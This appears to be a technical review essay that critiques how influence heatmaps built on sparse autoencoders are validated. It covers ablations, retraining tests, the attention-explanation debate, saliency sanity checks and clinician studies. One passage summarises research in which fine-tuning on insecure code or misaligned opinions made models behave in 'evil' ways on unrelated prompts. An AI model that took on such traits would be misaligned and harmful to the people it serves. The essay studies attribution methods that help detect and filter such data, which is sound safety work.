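|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 64.6% | 46.0% | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 96.4% | 65.6% | 8.27 | 4.45 |
| 200 | 100% | 86.2% | 9.49 | 10.34 |

The figures for 100 features at layer 10 suggest that the ablation broke the model instead of removing a piece of knowledge. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so a model that had lost the relevant knowledge and guessed would still repeat its original answer about a quarter of the time, and its loss would be about 1.39. The loss rose by 8.27, so the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of about 3,900 on average, far below the level of guessing. The cause may be the effect Delisle and Tan identified, in which removing a feature upsets the balance between features that normally cancel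 each other out. The result for ten features is more informative. Ablating them roughly halved the probability of the right answer and changed 38.4 per cent of answers.

Yu and colleagues treat the higher rate of changed answers as a reason to prefer layer 10. They also write in their table's caption that loss rises less at layer 10, but it rises more there for every $k$ except 200. The difference may partly reflect depth, because damage at layer 10 passes through three more layers before it reaches the output. Removing random features at both layers would show how much of the difference depth explains.

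Yao and colleagues ran the same tests on models that take in images. On GQA questions with Gemma, removing the top 256 of 8,192 features by influence changed 38.3 per cent of answers, while removing the top 256 by activation changed 8.3 per cent. Keeping only the top 64 features recovered the original answer in 75.0 per cent of cases with the influence ranking and 48.3 per cent with the activation ranking. These percentages fit a test set of 60 questions, which is a small sample, but the gap between 23 changed answers and 5 is large.

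### Why activation is a weak guide to removal

Influence rankings may beat activation rankings simply because they use derivatives. Guo and colleagues proved that statistics about when features fire do not generally determine what an intervention on those features would do. Suppose features A and B have equal activations in every observed text, and the model's output equals B's activation. Regressing the output on A gives a slope of 1, yet switching off A alone would not change the output. If the output equalled A's activation instead, the data would be the same, but switching off A would reduce the output to zero.

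The general proof uses the same idea. Let $F(x)$ be the output for hidden state $x$, let $x_1$ be one of the observed hidden states, and let $\zeta$ be a vector at right angles to every difference between observed hidden states. Now define a second function:

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero for every observed hidden state, so any correlation or average calculated from the observations is the same for both functions. But if an intervention moves the hidden state by $u$, its effects under the two functions differ by $\zeta^{\top}u$. If $u$ points even partly outside the directions in which the observed states vary, this difference can take any value, depending on $\zeta$. Researchers with access to the model can resolve the ambiguity by computing its gradient, which also measures the response in directions where the observed states don't vary.

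Guo and colleagues compared gradients with a linear probe, which regressed the answer's log-probability on a feature's activity at the last position of the prompt. When they switched off single features, the probe correctly predicted the sign of the effect in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, against more than 90 per cent for the gradient. The probe's figures look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that is inactive at the last position, even if the feature matters earlier in the prompt. In three of the four models, about a third of the selected features had almost no effect according to the probe but a real one according to the gradient.

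One example from Guo and colleagues uses a Gemma model that completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method based on activations ranked one feature first, but removing it barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this case after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. In a broader comparison, they used gradients to select sets of up to ten features per task. For every combination of model and task, removing these sets had larger effects on held-out prompts than removing sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

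A ranking based on derivatives should therefore beat an activation ranking in an ablation test, even if it uses no training data. GradSAE, the method from Shu and colleagues that multiplies activation by the derivative of the output, did so by a wide margin. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues compare their influence rankings with a derivative ranking that uses no training data, so their ablations show that influence rankings can identify features the answer depends on, but not that tracing the training data helped identify them.

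### Why the feature tests do not reach the colours

The feature ablations average influence over many training examples, so they cannot show whether the colours in any one sentence are correct. If we moved the strongest colour in the sentence about moving stars from "Earth" to "when", without changing any feature's total influence, the results of the necessity and sufficiency tests would stay the same. This is because the ablations act on the features of the test question and never use the positions in the training text.

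These tests are also weak evidence that the method found the right training examples. Yao and colleagues removed the image from each test example and recalculated influence. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the strength of each feature's influence with and without the image had a rank correlation between 0.54 and 0.80. But the average overlap between the two lists of the eight most influential training examples was at most 7.3 per cent in any combination, and zero in three of them.

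Removing the image changes the question, so some change in the chosen training examples is reasonable. But the experiment shows that two almost separate sets of examples can produce similar feature rankings. A ranking could therefore do well in an ablation test even if the method had chosen the wrong examples.

### Switching a feature off only where it fires

Yao and colleagues also tested whether features matter at the positions where they fire. For each feature, they identified the word most associated with it, such as "bottle", and switched the feature off only on the image patches where it was active. They then measured how much the loss on that word rose, as a share of the rise when they switched off every feature on every patch:

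$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{loss with the feature off} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with all image features off} - \text{normal loss}}$$

As a control, they did the same with another feature that was active on a similar number of patches in the same image. The grounding effect is the first feature's share minus the control's. Suppose the loss on "bottle" is normally 2.0 and rises to 5.0 without any image features. If switching off the bottle feature raises the loss to 2.3 and switching off the control raises it to 2.05, the shares are 0.10 and 0.017, and the grounding effect is 0.083.

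This is close to the actual result for the full method, which was 0.084 on VizWiz photographs with the Qwen model. The ordinary SAE scored 0.048, and versions with only some of the extra training objectives scored 0.012 and 0.039. All four effects were statistically significant, but switching off one feature left most of the word's dependence on the image intact. This is unsurprising because many features fire on each patch and several may carry the same information.

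The test supports the claim that some features carry information about a word from the patches where they fire. However, it does not use influence scores, and it removes a feature from all its active patches at once. The control feature also fires on different patches, so a difference in results could come from either the feature or the location. A test of the heatmap's colours would compare the effect of removing a feature from its highest-scoring patches with the effect of removing the same feature from its lowest-scoring ones.

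Yao and colleagues could not run the grounding test on Gemma at layer 19, where they placed its SAE. In Gemma's upper layers, attention reuses information the model stored for each position at an earlier layer, so a change to an image patch at layer 19 cannot affect the words after it.

This should also affect Gemma's influence maps, although Yao and colleagues do not discuss it. If the loss covers only text, the derivative of $P$ with respect to a feature on an image patch at layer 19 should be zero, so a position-wise influence map of the image should be blank. Any highlights on Gemma's images would then have to show activation rather than influence.

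The same design may have weakened the activation ranking in the Gemma ablations. If Yao and colleagues measured activation over the whole sequence, the ranking would favour features that fire on the many image patches, where switching them off cannot change the answer. The gap between 38.3 and 8.3 per cent could therefore be larger than in a model without this design.

### Removing training examples and retraining

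Neither heatmap team retrained a model to check its scores, though Yao and colleagues list validation against retraining as future work. Other researchers have done so for whole training examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measured influence on a concept instead of influence on one test answer. They represent the concept by a direction $v$ in the model's hidden state, found with a probe or taken from an SAE. With $a(x)$ as the hidden state for input $x$, the influence of a training example on the concept is

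$$I_v = -\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

A positive score means that extra weight on the example would strengthen the concept in the model's response to the test input. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of the sign. They use the score to reduce the bias of ordinary influence scores towards shared words.

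In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was normal, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistakes in mathematics or misaligned opinions. Training on such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They ranked the examples by influence on traits such as "evil", removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained, and had another language model score the result from 0 to 100.

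Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and training only on them increased it. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a small selected subset produced a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. These retraining results are much stronger evidence than an ablation on the test input, because the researchers changed the training data and observed a change in the resulting model.

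In this experiment, Kowal and colleagues also used features from an SAE trained on a different model, but only to group the training examples by which features fired on them. They then added up each group's influence. When they removed the most influential groups and retrained, Concept Influence again worked better than ordinary influence. The method never divides one example's influence among its features or words, so it could succeed even if a heatmap of each example were wrong.

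Simply comparing examples with the concept direction can also pick out useful ones. In a test on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by people, the best method was a filter that takes the dot product of an example's hidden state with $v$ and uses no gradients. Training on the 5 per cent of conversations that the filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset, and the instruction-following score was 67 in both cases. The filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. But the filter sometimes failed completely to identify harmful examples when the training data looked very different from the test questions, as with the mathematical mistakes. Because a filter without gradients can do well in a filtering test, success in one does not show that the details of an influence calculation are correct.

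In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) calculated the influence of training examples on particular attention heads, including induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. They did this for four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then repeated part of the training with up to 10 per cent of the examples left out or duplicated, keeping the data order and random seeds the same. Leaving out high-influence examples delayed the formation of the heads, while duplicating them sped it up. As a control, they left out or duplicated the same number of random examples, which had almost no effect.

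Even so, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether Chen and colleagues removed or duplicated the influential examples, so those examples mainly affected when the heads formed. In a heatmap test, replacing a word could similarly slow learning without changing the final model, so it would help to measure the test loss several times during training.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used SAE features to flag questionable examples among 200 that teach a model when to refuse requests. People reviewed the flagged examples and removed those whose main effects seemed unintended. After retraining, accuracy on 200 test prompts was 84.0 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent when all the examples were used, a difference of nine prompts in a single training run. Removing examples with an automatic rule gave 80.0 per cent. Habibi and colleagues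 acknowledge that they did not test removing random examples and that the filtered sets differed in size and balance, so the gain may not come from the particular examples they removed.

### Changing the coloured words and retraining

None of the studies discussed here edits the highlighted words in training data and retrains the model. Lee and colleagues came close by giving certain tokens extra weight during training, but they chose the tokens by their role in the text, not from a heatmap. Work on detoxification may include a closer precedent. For example, *IF-Guide* (2025), which Kowal and colleagues cite, uses influence functions to make language models less toxic.

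Editing a single training sentence would probably have too small an effect to measure. The sentence about moving stars has a summed influence of 44.27, and the OpenBookQA training set has about 5,000 examples. If that score is accurate, removing the whole sentence should change the test loss by about $44.27/5{,}000 = 0.009$. Replacing a few of its words should usually do less, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the difference. Removing twenty sentences with similar scores should change the loss by about 0.18, which would be easier to detect.

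An experiment could therefore use 50 test questions that the model answers correctly only after fine-tuning, with 20 highly ranked training examples for each. The examples should stay highly ranked when the curvature solver runs for longer, and an example that is influential for two questions should be assigned to only one. In each example, the researchers would replace the three most strongly coloured words with neutral ones that fit the grammar. Someone who has not seen the heatmap should choose the replacements and check that the training answer is still correct. Otherwise the edit could teach the model something false, which would raise the test loss for a different reason.

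The control edits would replace three weakly coloured words in the same example. These words should match the coloured ones in length, frequency and part of speech, and in two less obvious ways:

- **Overlap with the test question.** "Earth", "axis" and "sky" appear in both the star sentence and the Orion question. If the control words did not also appear in the test question, the experiment might show only that shared words matter.
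- **Damage to the training example.** Replacing "rotating" makes a question harder to understand than replacing "when". The control edits should raise the original model's loss on the training example by about as much as the coloured edits do.

When a sentence does not contain enough matching words, the researchers could make a second heatmap of it for an unrelated test question and replace the words highlighted in that one. This would test whether the colours reflect the particular answer or just mark the important words in the sentence.

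The table shows what a successful result might look like, with invented losses averaged over the 50 test questions.

| Change to the 20 training examples | Test loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | |
| Replace matched control words | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Replace words that also appear in the test question | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Replace coloured words | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Remove the examples | 0.68 | 0.18 |

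Testing each question separately would require thousands of training runs, but each run could test all the questions at once by randomly assigning one of the five conditions to each. With 50 runs, each question would receive each condition about ten times, and no run would change more than a fifth of the training set. Edits for one question might affect another, but the random assignment would keep them from consistently favouring one condition. If the loss on each question varies by about 0.3 between runs, independently of the other questions, the average difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 0.02. The invented difference of 0.08 between coloured and control words would be easy to detect.

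The researchers should set the pass criterion before training. A reasonable criterion would require the coloured edits to raise the test loss at least twice as much as the control edits, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. The coloured edits should also have a larger effect than replacing shared words, which can be found without calculating influence. If removing the examples entirely has no effect, the experiment cannot be used to test the colours, because the examples were not influential. If the coloured and control edits have similar effects, the method has found useful examples but not the words that made them useful.

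The same design could compare the pooled and position-wise maps by replacing words that only one of them colours strongly. It could also test the signs of the scores, because replacing words scored as harmful should lower the test loss if the signs are right.

A variation would test the positions instead of the words. The researchers would insert the SAE, freeze the layers below it, and train only the upper layers, to match Yu and colleagues' influence formula. During training, they would set the highlighted feature to zero at the coloured token and leave the text unchanged. As a control, they would zero the same feature at a token where it is about as active but has a low influence score. If switching off the feature at "sky" raised the test loss but replacing the word "sky" did not, the heatmap would have found an influential position, but the information there would probably have come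 from other words, such as "Earth" or "rotating".

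## What the dispute over attention maps implies for these heatmaps

In 2019, researchers argued about whether the words highlighted in an attention map are the words that mattered. An attention map colours each word of an input by how much weight a model gives it. Attention maps do not involve training data, but like influence heatmaps, they can look convincing whether or not their colours are right. The dispute produced several tests that take much less computation than a large retraining experiment, and most of them have a version for influence heatmaps.

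### Different attention, same answer

The models in the dispute were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer gives the hidden states weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to 1, and the model classifies the text from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with the largest weights are responsible for the model's answer. If they are, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

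Jain and Wallace measured how well attention weights agree with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball, the figures were 0.08 and 0.05. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, because its hidden states mix information from many words and the map assigns each state to a single word. SAE influence maps also colour one token for a hidden state that draws on many tokens.

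Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, attention highlighted "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the model's output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For this review, the search moved the highlight from "waste" to "was", and the model still scored the review 0.01. The search succeeded for many texts. An exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the output.

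Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from a trained model, which computes its weights from the text using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. An average film review also has 179 weights that combine into a single output, so many combinations unsurprisingly give the same result, especially when the search treats each review separately. They added that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

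"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four stricter tests. One sets all the attention weights equal. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so attention contributed little that a map could explain. Another test retrains the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance.

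A third test trains a complete second model to give the same outputs as the first with different attention, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the two models' outputs, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second difference counts. On film reviews, this adversary performed as well as the original model, and its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore partly right even under the stricter rules, although the trained adversary could not move attention as freely as their search had.

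For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
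| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every dataset, while the adversary's weights did much worse than the original ones on three of the four. So attention had picked out words useful for the task, even though other weights could produce the same answers.

Later work did not settle the dispute. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) pointed out that without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, researchers cannot tell whether an adversary has found a false explanation or a second valid one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the trained adversary to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. Yu and colleagues cite both 2019 papers, but they object to attention maps because the maps explain a single run of the model and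 not its training. They do not ask whether other maps could be equally valid alternatives to their own.

### Other colourings of the same training example

Alternative heatmaps are possible, at least in principle. With the pooled projection, a feature's total influence does not constrain how its colour should spread over the text. Position-wise scores follow from the derivatives, so nobody can rearrange them by hand, but they still depend on the SAE.

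Suppose a hidden state is a single number, which an SAE rebuilds as 5 at "Earth" and 2 at "sky". The derivative of $P$ is −1 at "Earth" and −2 at "sky". Each token's total position-wise score is minus the derivative times the difference between the rebuilt value and the SAE's offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. With an offset of 1, the scores are 4 and 2, so "Earth" gets the stronger colour. Another SAE could have an offset of −4 and larger activations that rebuild the same values. Its scores would be 9 and 12, so "sky" would get the stronger colour, even though the language model would behave identically.

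Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since ordinary training might never produce an offset of −4. A fairer test would be to train several SAEs normally, fine-tune the language model from several seeds, and measure how much the colours vary. Training another SAE to reconstruct well while changing the colours as much as possible would then show how much further they can change. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report such a test.

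### Comparing a map with raw activations

To test attention, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the hidden state with the largest attention weight by setting that weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1. In the vast majority of cases, the model's decision did not change. They then removed hidden states in order of attention until the decision changed, and repeated this with the states ordered by gradient, by the product of attention and gradient, and at random.

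If a ranking is good, removing only its top few items should change the model's decision. Ranking by attention often did better than random order, but in every model that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Multiplying the gradient by attention often improved the gradient ranking slightly. In models that processed words separately, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

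The obvious alternative to an influence map is a map of raw activations. Neither heatmap team compared the two for tokens. A pooled map of a single feature would be the same as an activation map, except for its overall strength and sign.

Researchers could apply a version of Serrano and Smith's test to position-wise maps. They would zero the SAE code at one token after another, starting with the most strongly coloured, and count how many tokens it takes to halve $P$. If removing tokens in order of total activation halved $P$ with no more removals, the derivatives would have added nothing to the map.

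### Randomising the model and its labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a map depends on what the model has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, from the output layer downwards, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients along the way, gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

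In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a model until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the images, although the labels no longer had any relation to them.

The results most relevant to SAE influence maps concern the product of input and gradient. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map of this product. The ranking of scores by absolute size also stayed similar, but when they included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The product is zero wherever the input is zero, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is. The team found this effect especially strong for sparse inputs, such as digits on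 a blank background.

Influence scores also multiply a sparse code, here the SAE's, by a derivative. With 256 of 2,048 features active, seven in eight features score zero at any position, whatever the layers above have learned. A pooled map of a single feature would fail the test outright. The lower layers and the SAE produce the activations, so randomising the upper layers would not alter them. It would alter the feature's total influence, but rescaling within the sentence removes the size of that total. Feature 1338 would therefore still colour "Earth rotating on its axis" in the same pattern, unless its total was zero or changed sign and the map showed the change. A position-wise map could change, but only among the tokens where the feature fires.

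Neither heatmap team reports randomising weights or labels, although vision researchers still run the weight test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Two versions would suit fine-tuned language models:

- **Undoing the fine-tuning.** Removing the LoRA changes from the upper layers alone would leave the SAE codes as they are. A map that stayed the same could still be right about which words are useful, but it would not be evidence of what those layers learned from fine-tuning.
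- **Changing the answer.** Researchers could replace the correct answer to the star question with a wrong one and recompute the map, which would take about half a second on the Llama model. If the colours and signs stayed the same, they would reflect the wording of the question and not what its answer taught. A fuller test would fine-tune the model on shuffled answers.

These tests need careful design. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of weight randomisation depend on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the results also depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

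The images with several objects suggest a good test for text, because the right place for the colour is known in advance. One model could be trained on examples that each contain two science questions, with the answer depending only on the first. A second model would be trained on the same texts, but with answers that depend on the second question. If the influence maps are faithful, the colour should move from the first question to the second when the second model replaces the first.

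### A limit on scores that add up

Passing these tests would show that a map depends on the model, but not that it supports the conclusions readers draw from it. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, scores from methods that are complete and linear can be no better than random guessing at showing whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at a baseline, and linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. Integrated gradients have both properties.

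Suppose two models each take one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 3. As the input increases from 0 to 3, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 3, while the second's rises from 0 to 4 when the input reaches 2, then falls to 3. Any method that satisfies completeness gives the input a score of 3 in both models, but increasing the input slightly above 3 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

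If Yu and colleagues computed their full integral, the scores would have both properties with respect to $P$, so the theorem should apply. Their shortcut is not complete. It uses the derivative at the actual code, so it correctly gives the effect of a small change in one activation but can be wrong about the effect of turning the feature off. Neither version can be relied on for both effects. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the explanation is for, then testing that directly by running the model on changed inputs.

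### The four published cases

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Yu and colleagues publish highly plausible case studies, using questions that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. This choice is sensible because fine-tuning may have contributed little to an answer the model already knew. But the Llama model's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 30.8 points, so at least 30.8 per cent of the questions meet this condition, and they do not explain how they chose among them.

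The star question already states that the Earth's rotation makes the stars appear to move, and asks only *when* they do so. If the training loss covers only the answer, fine-tuning rewarded the model for choosing a time, whereas the Orion question requires a cause. The coloured words may still have mattered, but the map doesn't show whether the model learned about rotation or got better at astronomy questions in general. The summed influence of 44.27 is also hard to interpret without the scores of other training examples, because the second-ranked example might have scored 44 or 4.

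The conductor in the test question is a penny. Learning from the training example that electricity flows between conductors is not enough to identify a penny as one. Yu and colleagues argue that the influence comes from the shared mechanism and not from overlap between the answer options. But both questions are about electrical conductors, and the map colours that phrase most clearly, so overlap between the questions remains a possible explanation.

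In the asthma example, the answer to the test question is the terminal bronchioles, which are very small airways. The answer to the training question is pulsus paradoxus, an unusually large fall in blood pressure when breathing in. Neither answer implies the other. A doctor would recognise asthma in both texts and might find the match reassuring, but a keyword search could have found the same training example.

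Yu and colleagues do not compare their method with other ways of finding influential training data. They explain that most earlier methods work on the input and are judged by how they rank whole examples, so the usual tests do not transfer directly. But their method also ranks whole examples, so they could at least check whether BM25, a word-matching formula, ranks the same examples highest.

In the deep-sea animals example, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the original training example was relevant mainly because "angler fish" appeared among its answer options. The colours became more concentrated after they added a rationale, but this could come from rescaling or from the added words, which gave the map more text to colour. They mention recomputing influence but not retraining the model. If the model never trained on the rationale, the new map cannot show what the rationale taught it.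 A useful control would add a false rationale of the same length that names the same animals. If the colours became just as concentrated, the quality of the reasoning would not be the cause.

The paper's claims about tokens vary in strength. Its abstract presents the goal as finding "which tokens within them are responsible", and the Orion case refers to "concept-bearing tokens that mediate the model's prediction". The limitations section more carefully describes the token maps as "derived projections from latent influence, not the primary causal quantity". That description is the better guide to the case studies, because the paper's experiments test features, not tokens.

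### What a failing case would look like

All four cases end with a correct answer and a map that seems to make sense. Yao and colleagues also show a failure, from a set of questions about images. The influential training examples and features matched the relevant part of the image when the model answered correctly, and a conspicuous part associated with the mistake when it answered incorrectly. Yao and colleagues interpret the second map as a diagnosis of the error, which may be right, but this interpretation means they count both maps as successes.

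Their other examples can be interpreted with similar flexibility. When the model answered "jeans" to a question about what a man is wearing, the three most influential training examples also involved jeans. Yao and colleagues take this as support for the method. For a chest X-ray with oedema, a build-up of fluid, the most influential training example asked about consolidation, a different finding. They count this as support too, because the report in that example described congested blood vessels, which are closely related to oedema. It is hard to say what would count against the method if matching and differing labels both count in its favour.

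A clear failure would be a correct answer whose top training example is irrelevant, or a wrong answer with a map as sensible as the one for Orion. The fine-tuned Llama model still misses 27.2 per cent of OpenBookQA questions, so there are many wrong answers to examine. To explain these mistakes, researchers would need to measure influence on the loss for the answer the model chose. Influence on the loss for the correct answer shows what would have helped the model get the question right.

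Researchers could also colour the same training example for five test questions on the same subject, then ask readers to match each map to its question. The text is identical in all five maps, so only the colours could help. Guessing would get one in five right on average. If readers did no better than that, they would be learning nothing from the maps about the particular answer.

### Effects on people's decisions

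Yu and colleagues present their method as a way to make language models more trustworthy in healthcare, and compare it to a clinician asking for the source behind a medical decision. Neither heatmap team has tested whether the maps help people make better decisions. The closest large study used heatmaps that showed which parts of a chest X-ray had affected an AI model's diagnosis.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They showed the clinicians some predictions from a standard AI model and others from a deliberately biased one. They also compared the clinicians' judgments with and without heatmaps alongside the predictions.

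| What clinicians saw | Change from a baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased model, since the difference of about two points between the last two rows was not statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about influence maps, which require more judgment from the reader. A clinician would have to decide whether a training case is relevant, whether the coloured words are the reason, and whether the model drew the right lesson from them. In the asthma case, the map could show the same convincing match between symptoms even if the model's answer were wrong.

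More recent work on usability does not settle the question. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a tool that shows input-attribution heatmaps and other analyses alongside explanations written by an AI model. The 18 computer science students who took part gave the heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating of any item. Even novices answered 95 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, but these questions tested whether they understood the tool's analyses, not whether they could recognise a wrong answer. Eidt and Feldhus also checked the written explanations against the data behind each chart. Between 87 and 92 per cent of the statements about the heatmaps passed, so the text usually described the heatmap correctly, but this check did not test whether the heatmap described the model correctly.

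A trial of influence maps should therefore include many wrong answers and measure how often clinicians reject them. One group would see only the model's answer, a second would also see the top training case without colours, and a third would see that case with colours. A fourth would see it with the colours moved to other plausible medical words. If the third and fourth groups made equally good decisions, any benefit would come from reading a similar case or from having some words highlighted, not from the influence scores.
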